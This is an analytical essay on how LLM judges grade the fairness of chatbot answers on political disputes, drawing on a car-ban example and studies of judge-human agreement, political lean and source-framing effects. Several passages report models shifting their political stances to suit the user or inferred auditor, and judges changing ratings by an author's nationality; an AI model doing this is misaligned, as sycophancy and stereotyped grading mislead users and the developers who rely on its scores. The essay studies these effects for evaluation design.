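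Masking would be harder for the car ban. A developer could replace "motorists" and "campaigners" with "Group X" and "Group Y", but a complaint about parking or traffic noise would still reveal which group was which.

### The judges agree with each other, but do people agree with them?

The two judges' scores had a kappa of 0.64, weighted so that small disagreements count less than large ones. Kappa ranged from 0.51 for severity to 0.78 for attribution. These figures only measure how much one model agrees with another.

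Two master's students rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Claude agreed with the students most on framing (kappa 0.62) and least on attribution (0.38), although attribution was where the two judges agreed most with each other. Perhaps both judges respond to grammar, such as whether a sentence names who committed an act, while people consider who gets the blame overall.

The figures of 0.78 and 0.38 aren't strictly comparable, because half of the 50 pairs were the ones on which the judges disagreed most. When two judges give very different scores, at least one of them has to be far from the human score. Splitting the sample shows how much this matters:

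| Pairs | Annotators with each other | Claude with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| all 50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 25 chosen at random | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 25 on which the judges disagreed most | 0.67 | 0.24 |

On the random half, Claude came fairly close to the level of agreement between the annotators, although 25 pairs leave a wide margin of error (a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.81). The pairs in the last row were harder for people and much harder for Claude. A developer with two judges could therefore use their disagreements to decide which answers people should read.

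Agreement between the judges offers less reassurance. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on material in eight Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as the raters did, but their agreement with the raters was only 58% to 66% as high as the raters' agreement with each other. Most of that gap disappeared on the one rubric with a verifiable answer, but there is no verifiable answer to whether dissenters were treated fairly.

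Claude also gave lower scores than the annotators, by an average of 0.30 points per dimension, so it may have missed or discounted small differences. A mirrored design is most useful in those cases. A similar judge prompt in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reserves a score of 1, on a scale from 0 to 2, for subtle asymmetry that takes careful reading to detect.

### The false-balance objection

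In NEPC's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?*, a blog post about OpenAI's political bias test, the teacher Peter Greene objects to the idea that presenting both sides makes an answer unbiased. He writes that he doesn't need both sides of flat-earth theory or Holocaust denial. If a judge penalised every difference in the space or sympathy an answer gives each side, training a model on its scores would teach it to make false claims look respectable.

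Greene also argues that adding a slant to a question changes the question, so it isn't clear that a liberal and a conservative version should get similar answers. Abboud and colleagues avoid much of this problem by exchanging only the countries' names, but even that can change which answer is accurate. In one scenario, Saudi Arabia drops a 2,000-pound bomb on Yemeni civilians. When the roles were reversed, Qwen3.5-397B wrote that Yemen's forces can't drop such bombs, then analysed the attack as hypothetical. The judge gave this a 1 on framing, argumentation and attribution, all in Yemen's favour.

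The remark may well be correct, but the rubric counts any objection to the facts as unequal treatment if the model raises it for only one country. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3% of pairs in conflict or tension, and leaving out every pair with a rejected premise lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.27. A developer who saw only the overall score couldn't tell whether the model had favoured a country or corrected a mistake.

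The best reply to the objection is that fair treatment requires an answer to state a dissenting claim accurately and give reasons for rejecting it. It doesn't require equal endorsement or equal space. Suppose some opponents of the car ban say it is a secret plan to confine residents to their own districts. A fair answer could say, "Some opponents believe the ban is meant to stop people leaving their district. The proposal limits where cars may go, but anyone can still cross the city on foot, by bicycle or by bus." This rejects the claim in two sentences without calling anyone paranoid. A single-answer judge with a suitable rubric should pass it, even if the answer gives a whole paragraph to shops.

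OpenAI (2025) takes a similar position in its Model Spec. Its models should present the strongest arguments for each view, but give each one attention according to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. Where no valid opposing view exists, the model should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". It may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but it shouldn't condemn the theory wholesale. The definition of user invalidation also excludes factual disagreement, so a model can correct a user without losing marks for invalidation.

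A mirrored design can accommodate the reply only if the judge compares the standards the model applies to each side, rather than the outcomes. If supporters of the ban made an equally baseless claim, such as that exhaust fumes turn buildings to dust within a week, the model should correct it just as plainly and politely. The judge would check whether the model demands the same evidence from both sides, even if it corrects one side more often.

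### Deciding which disputes are legitimate

This reply works only if someone has decided which claims are open to dispute. OpenAI's heading for asymmetric coverage applies where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", but the published version of the judge's instructions doesn't list those disputes. Unless the full version does, the judge has to decide which disputes qualify. Anthropic asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", which also leaves open who decides whether a consensus exists.

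The Model Spec gives some examples. It treats the shape of the earth as a factual question and the legality of euthanasia as a moral question on which the model shouldn't take a stance. On whether slavery should be legal, it wants the model to say clearly that slavery is wrong. These cases are easy to classify. The car ban is harder because it mixes values with facts, so a rubric would need to classify individual claims instead of the whole topic:

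| Dissenting claim | Type | What a fair answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy access matters more than quiet streets" | value judgment | state it as its holders would, with their reasons |
| "Shops will lose customers" | unsettled factual claim | give the reasons and evidence on both sides |
| "The ban is a plan to confine residents" | factual claim that the proposal contradicts | state it accurately and explain why it is wrong |

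Even the dismissive answer's score should depend partly on this classification. The answer should lose marks for its insult whatever the status of the opponents' claims. But it also says that nobody who cares about the city's future takes these claims seriously. A judge might read this as a blunt summary of the evidence if it classified the harm to shops as a disproved claim, but should treat it as a false statement about the opponents if it classified the question as open.

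If the rubric doesn't cover such points, the judge decides them based on its training, and its political leanings may affect the result. The developer may never notice, because the output is only a score. It would be safer for people from both sides to classify the main claims before grading. For claims not on their list, the judge could report which type it assumed. A reader who disagreed with a score could then see whether the dispute was about the answer or about how the claim was classified.

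## Which people should a judge agree with, and how closely?

People also have to check a judge's grades, and the result depends on which people do the checking. Suppose a chatbot writes that opponents of the car ban "may not want to give up a convenience". A supporter of the ban may read this as a harmless guess, and an opponent may read it as an insult. Any verdict the judge gives will agree with only one of them.

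High agreement with people is therefore evidence that a judge shares their view of fairness. It is evidence that the judge assesses fairness correctly only if those people could notice the faults that matter.

### Four possible references

| Human reference | What close agreement would suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | the judge shares the prevailing view of what is fair | a small group's objections disappear in the vote |
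| Experts | the judge applies a trained standard | experts may share a political outlook |
| Each political side, separately | the judge is no closer to one side than to the other | raters may mark an answer down for its conclusion |
| The dissenters whose treatment is at issue | the judge notices what dissenters notice | dissenters have the strongest reason to dislike the answer |

Which people a judge should agree with depends on the criterion. Opponents of the ban know better than anyone whether an answer states their case accurately. They may not know better whether a reason supports a claim, so for that criterion a developer might prefer people trained in argument, whatever their politics. Dissenters are the most likely to notice when an answer treats dissent dismissively, but OvertonBench's participants could rate an answer low just because it rejected their view. A narrow question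 such as "Would you accept this as a summary of your view?" reduces that problem because it separates accuracy from agreement better than "Was this answer fair to you?"

### A judge that satisfies the majority

Suppose ten people grade 100 answers about the car ban. Eight support the ban and two oppose it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the supporters always agree with one another, and so do the opponents. The majority verdict is always the supporters' verdict.

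| Number of answers | Supporters | Opponents | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | fair | fair | 50 fair, 10 unfair |
| 20 | unfair | unfair | 10 fair, 10 unfair |
| 20 | fair | unfair | 20 fair |

The raters disagree on 20 answers, which contain polite remarks about motorists' motives that only the opponents object to. The judge matches the majority on 80 answers, with a kappa of 0.38. It matches the opponents on 60, with a kappa of 0.09, which is barely better than chance. Of the 40 answers that the opponents consider unfair, the judge marks only 10 as unfair.

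Averaging over all ten raters doesn't reveal the problem, because the average agreement is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%. If the developer changes the judge so that it fails the 20 disputed answers, its agreement with the opponents rises to 80% and its agreement with the majority falls to 60%. A developer who chose between the two versions by majority agreement would keep the original, which disagrees with the opponents on all 20 disputed answers.

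Researchers often drop the items that human labellers disagree on, which would hide the difference altogether. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, reran a test in which two trained assistants had labelled tweets by whether they concerned content moderation. The test counts only tweets on which the assistants agreed, so it leaves out 156 of 2,559 tweets in one sample and 69 of 480 in another. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes from fairly factual labels, but in the car-ban example it would remove the 20 disputed answers. The judge would then match both groups on 60 of the remaining 80 and appear to serve them equally well.

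The opponents may still be wrong about the disputed answers, either because they object to the conclusion or because they read contempt into a neutral sentence. But with separate figures for each group, the developer would at least know which 20 answers to read.

### Raters from both parties

In Model Slant, a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, about 10,000 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions and made about 180,000 assessments of the answers' slant. Republicans and Democrats both saw most of the models as leaning left, but Republicans saw a stronger lean. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, participants saw less slant.

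The agreement on direction is persuasive because it doesn't depend on which party supplies the raters. The disagreement on size is a problem because it makes the average rating depend on the sample's party mix. Suppose Republicans place an answer 4 points left of centre and Democrats 1 point left. The average is 2.5 in an evenly split sample but 1.9 in one that is 70% Democratic. A developer who adjusted a judge to match either average would build that sample's party mix into the judge. The ratings also don't show which party is closer to the truth, since Republicans may be oversensitive to left-leaning language or Democrats may be too used to it to notice.

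Model Slant gives a good reason to recruit people from both sides and report their ratings separately, but it doesn't show that the two sides would agree about procedural fairness. Readers on both sides could see that the fair answer about the car ban leans towards a ban, and still disagree about whether the answer treats the ban's opponents well.

### The ceiling that human disagreement sets

When people disagree with one another, no judge can agree with all of them. Denney and DiGiuseppe show how to calculate the limit this puts on a judge's agreement with people. They tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a choice and its probabilities instead of text, on tasks from seven published political science studies. In one task, the model reads two survey participants' explanations of how US interest rates rise and fall, then picks the more knowledgeable participant. The term "experts" is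 used loosely for the human judges in this task, who were survey participants whose own answers had scored highest for knowledge.

More than one person judged 140 of the pairs. Two judgments of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time. No scorer could have matched more than 87.1% of the judgments, and JEV matched 80.1%.

If three people compare a pair and split two to one, a judge can match at most two of their three judgments. Adding up the larger side for every pair gives the ceiling, the most judgments any judge could match. The 140 pairs received 357 judgments, and the ceiling is 87.1% of them, or about 311. JEV matched about 286, which is 92% of the ceiling.

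It may seem odd that JEV agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another, but this takes no special insight. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, while a judge that sides with the majority matches two people out of three. More generally, if each person picks the majority's choice with probability *p*, then

- two people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²
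- a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with one person with probability *p*

Exceeding human agreement is a low bar, since a judge can do it by always giving the usual opinion. Setting the first expression to 0.752 gives a *p* of about 0.86, so such a judge would beat the human figure by about ten points. JEV fell short of that. By the same formula, if Anthropic's human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time, a judge that followed their majority would match a single grader about 92% of the time.

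The ceiling also affects how developers should compare judges. On all 460 judgments in the interest-rate task, GPT-4o mini matched people 82.4% of the time, GPT-4o 81.7%, and GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model, 78.0%. Denney and DiGiuseppe caution that gaps of a few points are small next to the raters' own disagreement. A developer who picked GPT-4o mini on this evidence might well be relying on a chance difference.

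For procedural fairness, a high score relative to the ceiling can even be a bad sign. The calculation treats the losing side of each split as error. That is reasonable when people slip up while comparing explanations of interest rates, but not when the same people lose every time. In the car-ban example, the ten raters are unanimous on 80 answers and split eight to two on 20, so the ceiling is

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 80% = 96%

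A judge that copied the supporters on every answer would get a perfect result by this measure, but it would also pass all 20 answers that only the opponents consider unfair.

### Closer to people than they are to each other

Correlations can mislead in the same way. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business specialists wrote 413 questions based on real cases and graded the answers of six language models. Two specialists graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored it on five criteria, checked it against a list of required points, and ranked the six answers by preference. A judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then did the same three tasks.

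| Kendall's rank correlation | Between two experts | Between the judge and one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Scores on five criteria | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 |

On every measure, the judge's ranking agreed with an expert's more closely than another expert's did. Its scores matched the experts' less well. On the 1-to-5 criteria, it gave the best model, Fable 5, an average of 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72 where they gave 3.04. On the checklist, it matched the experts' average for Fable 5 but scored the other five models 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the experts did. To pass, a single answer needed an average of 3, among other requirements. If that threshold were applied to Mistral Large's overall average, the model would pass on the experts' scores and fail on the judge's.

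Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's correlations are higher only because its scores are more widely spread. Spread alone can't explain this, because stretching the scores doesn't change the order of the answers. One more likely cause is the majority effect described above. An expert's ranking reflects personal taste as well as quality, so a judge that follows the common opinion will agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other.

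Another possible cause is that some models are better than others. A judge could use this without reading anything, by ranking the six models in the same order for every question, from Fable 5 down to Mistral Large. The experts' average ranks for the models, which run from 2.13 to 4.87, allow a rough estimate of how well such a judge would do. If an expert's preference for the higher-placed of two models grows in proportion to the distance between them in that order, the judge would have a Kendall correlation of about 0.40 with one expert's preferences. That is higher than the 0.34 between two experts and only modestly lower than the real judge's 0.47.

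This matters for fairness because a judge could learn which model usually treats people well, perhaps from its style, and achieve a fairly high correlation without assessing individual answers. It could rank the models correctly and still miss an answer in which the fairest model calls motorists lazy. The study tested only one judge, on business advice, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

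The experts agreed with one another most on the checklist, which asked whether the answer made particular points. A developer who wants more dependable human ratings to compare a judge with could ask people similarly specific questions, such as whether an answer mentions customers who live far from a bus route.

### When people agree and the judges don't

A low correlation between a judge and people can mean that the people's ratings are too noisy to predict, as they may have been in the study of legal reasoning. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, describes a case in which that excuse isn't available. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. The answers came from a small version of GPT-2 and covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Two small open models then scored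 each answer three times with the same rubric:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overscoring, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Both judges almost always gave the same score when asked again, and those scores were usually wrong by a wide margin. LLaMA was more consistent but less accurate, so consistency would have been a poor basis for choosing between them. The judges' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either judge's did with people's, so comparing the two judges wouldn't have exposed the problem.

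These judges are far weaker than current ones, and the correlation of 0.967 is remarkably high for nine people using a 100-point scale. A panel of motorists and anti-car campaigners would probably agree much less closely when grading how an answer treats dissent. Tiwari's result is useful mainly as a warning that a developer who reports only that a judge gives the same score on repeated runs has not shown that the score means anything.

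### Who has checked the judges of political answers?

Scoring political stance is a related task, although it measures slant rather than procedural fairness. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models shift their political stance to suit the user. Three judges scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers averaged the scores. To check the scores, the researchers had three volunteers from their laboratory rate 100 answers on a seven-point scale. The judges' average correlated at 0.626 with the volunteers' average.

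The researchers deliberately took all 100 answers from conversations in which the user had revealed both an identity and an opinion, because the judges agreed with one another least on these. Still, a correlation of 0.626 means that the judges' scores account for only about 39% of the variation in the volunteers' ratings. Fu and colleagues conclude that the judges capture the overall direction but may disagree substantially with people about individual answers. They don't report how well the volunteers agreed with one another, so we don't know how high a correlation to expect from even a good judge. Their account of the check also omits the volunteers' politics, which matters because the task was to place answers on the American left–right spectrum.

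The judges in that study also flagged four kinds of bias. Two of these, selection bias and framing bias, are close to procedural fairness. Selection bias means omitting one side's facts or arguments, and framing bias includes loaded contrasts and hedging only one side's claims. The volunteers rated only stance, so their ratings can't be used to check whether the flags are accurate.

None of the studies described so far compares a judge with politically varied raters on all three criteria. OvertonBench and Model Slant used politically varied raters but asked them about representation and slant, while Poli-Bias tested a judge of unequal treatment against only two students. Evidence that a judge grades procedural fairness as people on both sides see it therefore has to be combined from studies of related tasks.

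### One reading of a vague word

Some disagreement between raters arises because they understand "fair" differently. If a developer asks ten people whether an answer is fair, one may check that both sides get equal space, another that the answer takes no side, and a third that it states each view accurately and without contempt. Applied to the three answers about the car ban, those readings give different verdicts every time:

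| Reading of "fair" | Fair answer | Empty answer | Dismissive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space for both sides' arguments | pass | pass | pass |
| Takes no side | fail | pass | fail |
| States each view accurately and without contempt | pass | fail | fail |

A judge that has to return one verdict must settle on one reading of fairness, or on some unstated mixture. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" to mean that a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out and contest its meaning. The paper lists fairness among the "essentially contested concepts", whose meaning rival communities continue to dispute. Fixing the meaning of such a word gives one community's reading authority over the others.

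A word can be unclear in two ways. It is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, and vague if it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. Choosing whether a word means equal space or accurate treatment resolves an ambiguity. Deciding whether "may not want to give up a convenience" counts as contempt resolves vagueness, and remains difficult after the developer has chosen a meaning. A rubric can resolve the ambiguity in one sentence, but it can't list every borderline remark.

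People and institutions also settle the meaning of vague words all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer three reasons why it is worse for a model to do so. Models are cheap and always available, so one model's habit of interpretation affects a vast number of cases. Users tend to treat a model's output as final, whereas they see another person's opinion as open to argument. And an institution such as a court usually fixes a meaning through a recognisable procedure, with an identifiable author whom others can challenge.

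The argument about scale applies especially to judges. Ten human graders interpret "fair" in ten different ways, and the developer can tell from their disagreement that the question was unclear. A single model judge applies much the same interpretation to every answer, so the developer doesn't see that disagreement. The concern about procedure is weaker when the developer publishes a detailed rubric, because critics can then see which meaning was chosen and object to it. It is strongest when the rubric only says "rate the fairness of this answer" and leaves the choice of meaning to the judge.

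An average of ten scores that measure ten different things has no clear meaning, so someone has to choose an interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often do the same to be useful. The definition of procedural fairness used for the three criteria is also a choice, since it rejects the "takes no side" reading. Someone who believes chatbots should never favour a side of a political dispute could reasonably object to it.

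A developer can write separate rubrics for several readings of "fair" and grade the same answers under each, to show where the choice of reading changes the verdict. In those cases, the developer can report which reading produced the published score. Separate rubrics would also help with human raters, because people who disagree about whether an answer is "fair" may still agree that it takes a side, gives both cases equal space, and insults motorists.

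## Do the judge's own political leanings change the grade?

Most language models lean left when researchers ask for their opinions. This opinion lean doesn't establish a grading bias, which is a tendency to give one side's answers higher or lower scores than they deserve. A person who supports the car ban can still give full marks to a well-argued case against it, and a model judge might do the same, so grading bias needs separate evidence.

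There is strong evidence that models lean politically when asked for their opinions, but the lean depends on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models answered three sets of political questions. On the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, every model averaged left of centre, from −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick to −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican, the models' survey answers moved to the right. Models that started further left tended to move more (a correlation of 0.80), perhaps partly because they had more room to move. A judge's prompt usually contains a rubric and an answer, with no one asking for the judge's opinion, so a questionnaire can't show which lean, if any, affects the grade.

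A study could prove grading bias by showing that a judge gives unequal scores to equally good answers on opposite sides. If a judge scored the fair answer about the car ban above the version with its conclusion reversed, and also favoured the liberal version on many other topics, its politics would be the likely cause. One pair wouldn't be enough because scores vary by chance. Someone other than the judge would also have to confirm that the two versions in each pair were equally good. The main studies so far only partly meet this standard.

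### Where does a judge place the centre?

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested its judges with control answers. The benchmark puts a model through role-play scenarios on subjects such as unions and surveillance cameras, and judges score its responses from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The judges were Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the paper's early experiments, Grok had been the rightmost model, GPT the leftmost, and Claude fairly central.

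| Control answer | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 50.1 | 7.8 |
| Right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.6 |
| Balanced | 15.5 | 1.6 |

The judges separated the three answers clearly but placed the balanced one left of zero. Khetan and Khetan conclude that current judges don't treat neutrality as the exact centre. They also write that the models "strongly penalize right responses", but the scores don't show this. A score of −62.3 means the judges placed the answer far to the right, not that they thought it was bad, and the right-leaning answer may have been more forceful than the left-leaning one.

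The score of 15.5 could reflect the judges' politics or a political lean in the answer itself. Khetan and Khetan labeled the answer "balanced" themselves, and they don't report asking people from both sides whether that was accurate. If the answer leaned slightly left, 15.5 might be correct.

The scoring formula offers a third explanation. The judges never placed an answer on the left–right scale directly. They scored ten traits from 0 to 20, and the formula subtracts 10 from each score, multiplies the result by a weight and adds everything up. Traits that Khetan and Khetan associate with the left, such as egalitarianism, have positive weights, and those they associate with the right, such as respect for tradition, have negative ones. "Nuanced pragmatism", which means balancing competing values, has a weight of +0.875. "Moral certainty" has a weight of −1. A balanced answer will score high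 on nuance and low on certainty almost by definition. Suppose a judge gives it 18 for nuance, 2 for certainty and 10 for everything else. Its total is

(18 − 10) × 0.875 + (2 − 10) × (−1) = 7 + 8 = 15

These trait scores are invented, but they show that the formula could produce the published result even if neither the judges nor the answer leaned left.

The same weights mix slant with procedural fairness. If the fair answer about the car ban scored 18 for nuance and 4 for certainty, and the dismissive one scored the reverse, the formula would put the dismissive answer about 26 points further right only because it was contemptuous. Nuance and certainty also account for about a third of the gap between Claude (27.6) and Grok (−17.8) when their scores are calculated from the benchmark's published trait averages.

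Khetan and Khetan report high agreement among the judges (weighted kappa of 0.84 to 0.91), but they calculated it on the role-play responses, not the control answers. Even perfect agreement on the control answers wouldn't rule out a shared error, because all three judges could place every answer 15 points too far left. Agreement about the traits doesn't test the weights either. Judges with different leans did give the balanced answer nearly the same score, so whatever moved it off centre was probably something they had in common: a shared lean, the answer's wording or the formula.

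A mirrored control answer could narrow this down. Khetan and Khetan suggest mirroring the prompts and reversing the scale in future work, and a developer could do the same with the balanced answer by writing a version that leans equally far the other way, if it leans at all. If the two versions score *s*₁ and *s*₂, then

- the answer's own slant is (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ 2
- the shift that comes from the judge and the formula is (*s*₁ + *s*₂) ÷ 2

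Scores of 15.5 and −13.5 would give a slant of 14.5 and a shift of only 1, so the problem would be in the answer. Scores of 15.5 and 13.5 would give a slant of 1 and a shift of 14.5, so the problem would be in the judge. In that case, the trait scores would help show how much of the shift came from the weights.

### Choosing between two stances

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges stay neutral on questions that divide people. They collected ten datasets, including 100 debate topics from procon.org, such as whether protections for immigrants who arrived as children are good for America. Each model first answered the questions, with "debatable" as an option. Another copy of the model then argued each side in up to 100 words, and the model judged the two arguments. They counted a result as neutral if the model declared a tie when comparing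 the arguments (pairwise grading) or gave both the same score from 0 to 10 when grading them separately (pointwise grading). The table gives the share of neutral results on the procon.org topics.

| Model | Answering the question | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 26% |
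| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% |

Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the models' neutrality as answerers may be a facade. But the columns measure different things, since a question can be debatable even when one of two short arguments about it is better written. Pointwise neutrality is also a strict test, because scoring one argument 7 and the other 8 counts as taking a side. Across most tasks and models, the gap between the two scores averaged only 1.13 points.

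The percentages, like the even-handedness score in Anthropic's Paired Prompts, don't show which side won, and Radharapu and colleagues' examples don't consistently favour one side. The researchers found that models relied on constitutional precedent both on citizenship for children born in the US to undocumented immigrants and on removing "In God We Trust" from the currency. Precedent has traditionally favoured the liberal position on citizenship and the conservative one on the motto.

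Radharapu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge bare answers such as "yes" and "no". It gave them all very low scores, which were nearly the same for opposing answers. This is some evidence that GPT-4o doesn't simply prefer one side, although two scores near the bottom of the scale have little room to differ.

The prompt and the age of the models may also partly explain the low tie rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called most pairs similar in Paired Prompts, so judges don't always produce few ties, though that test used a different rubric and different rated models. To find out whether a judge favours a side, a developer should record the direction and size of each gap as well as the number of ties.

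### Recognising slant and preferring it

*Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) did record which party's articles models preferred. Seven small open-weight models each wrote a Democratic and a Republican article on 1,000 political topics. Each model then saw its own two articles on each topic, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the one it preferred. All seven chose the Democratic article more often, from 52% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 76% for Microsoft's Phi-4. With about 1,000 choices per model, chance could explain 52% but not 76%.

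The models also picked out the neutral article 68% to 85% of the time when given a socialist, a capitalist and a neutral article on the same economic headline, compared with 33% for guessing. But when asked which economic article they preferred, they chose the neutral one only 27% to 40% of the time. So a judge that can label slant accurately may still be swayed by it when picking a winner. The accuracy figures cover only economic articles, so they don't show how well the models recognise a neutral article about party politics.

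The preference for Democratic articles may not be a grading bias, because nobody checked that the two articles were equally good. Each model judged its own writing, and a model that had learned from more liberal journalism might write better Democratic articles and then correctly prefer them. A better test would have every model judge the same articles, after Democrats and Republicans had confirmed that each article was a good statement of its side.

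The question put to the judge also matters. A judge asked "Which article do you prefer?" can answer with its own preference, whereas a judge given a rubric for procedural fairness has something specific to assess. Kennedy and colleagues also asked which article was less biased, and the models' choices on political topics changed fairly little. This suggests that a narrower question doesn't automatically remove the preference. But "less biased" is still vague, and a judge that had to list the opposing views in each article might behave differently.

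### Whose idea of a credible source?

A judge of reason-giving may have to decide whether a source deserves trust, and Americans disagree sharply about which sources do. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three open-weight models' ratings of 27 American and 20 German news outlets with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose assessors served as the experts, and with surveys that separated people by political camp. The table shows rank correlations for the American outlets' credibility ratings.

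| Compared with | Llama 3.3 | Mixtral | GPT-OSS | The experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 | – |
| Democrats | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Independents | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Republicans | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.47 |

All three models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Wenzel Neves and colleagues point out that the experts were too, so the models may be following expert opinion rather than showing a left-wing bias. Mixtral's correlations support this explanation. If Mixtral resembled Democrats only because both resembled the experts, its correlation with Democrats should be roughly 0.84 × 0.72, or 0.60. It was 0.43, so there is no sign that Mixtral leans towards Democrats more than its agreement with the experts would explain. The estimate is rough, partly because the surveys and the expert ratings used different scales.

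This explanation shifts the dispute to whether the experts are biased. A Republican who thinks that fact-checkers lean left will regard a judge that copies them as biased too. The models may also be reproducing the experts' ratings from their training data, since GPT-OSS named one of the rating sources in 1.8% of its explanations. In that case, the high correlations would be weak evidence of how a model evaluates a source it hasn't seen rated.

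The models did much better at identifying which way an outlet leaned. Their ratings of the American outlets' political bias had correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 with Democrats' ratings and 0.67 to 0.70 with Republicans'. Democrats and Republicans largely agree on which way an outlet leans but disagree on whether to believe it. A judge could therefore label slant in a way both parties accept and still give less credit for reasons that come from outlets Republicans trust. Whether that is a bias or a sound assessment depends on how accurate those outlets are.

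### The same words from a different author

The easiest way to ensure that two texts are equally good is to use the same text twice. Germani and Spitale (2025) did this in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, changing only the supposed author. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements per topic on 24 disputed topics, for a total of 4,800. Every model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 assessments. One condition gave no author. In the other nine, the prompt attributed the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the US, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

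When no author was named, the average rating was above 90% for nearly every combination of writing model and judging model. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against the idea that models from different companies or countries have sharply opposed ideologies. It is weaker evidence that the models are neutral, because they were rating statements that they or similar models had written. In the examples on health care, all four models supported universal access. Models that share a political leaning will agree with one another's statements, and the test had no matching set of statements from the opposing political side.

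Naming an author changed the ratings. When the author was "a person from China", DeepSeek's average fell by 6 percentage points across all topics and by 24 on politics and international relations. On those international topics, Grok 2's fell by 14 and o3-mini's by 3, while Mistral's drop of 5 points was not statistically significant. Some individual statements changed far more:

| Judge | Position of the statement | Rating for "a person" | Rating with a nationality |
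|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Taiwan is a sovereign state | 85% | 0% (China) |
| DeepSeek | the media should be independent of government | 95% | 20% (China) |
| DeepSeek | Russia is wrong to wage war in Ukraine | 95% | 15% (China) |
| Grok 2 | health care should be universal and publicly funded | 95% | 0% (US) |

Germani and Spitale chose these examples to illustrate the mechanism, so the examples are not typical. In each, the model's explanation mentioned a mismatch between the statement and the author's country. DeepSeek, for instance, wrote that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models assume people share their government's position and then judge the statement from that position.

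This result is the clearest evidence that something other than a text's content can change its score, but it doesn't show an ordinary left–right lean. DeepSeek agreed strongly with the Taiwan statement until it was attributed to a Chinese author, so the drop came from a stereotype about the author, not from hostility to the view. The rating also measured agreement with a statement, which a judge is supposed to set aside when applying a rubric for procedural fairness.

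The result is still a warning for anyone who grades conversations, because users often reveal who they are. Suppose someone writes, "I'm a cyclist, and I think the car ban is a mistake." A judge that expects cyclists to support the ban might treat the objection as confusion that the chatbot should correct and pass an answer that dismisses it, but fail the same answer when a motorist raises the objection.

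### What can a mixed panel cancel out?

One remedy is to average several judges with different leans. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of how neutral the two encyclopedias are, used Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral as judges partly for this reason. Choosing such a panel requires knowing how each model leans, and the evidence on Grok is contradictory. The audit cites one evaluation that places Grok with the left-leaning majority and another in which it was the only right-leaning model of eight.

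Judges from different companies may also make the same mistakes. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how models mislabelled news articles as left, right or centre. Most pairs of models made detectably different errors, but the errors of Qwen and DeepSeek were not detectably different on race, immigration or abortion. On those topics, a panel with both models may be little better than a panel with one of them.

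Averaging judges' scores cancels their errors only when the errors point in opposite directions and are of similar size. Suppose two judges place every answer 10 points too far left and a third places it 4 points too far right. The average is still about 5 points too far left, and the median is 10 points too far left. Neither method helps if all three judges lean the same way.

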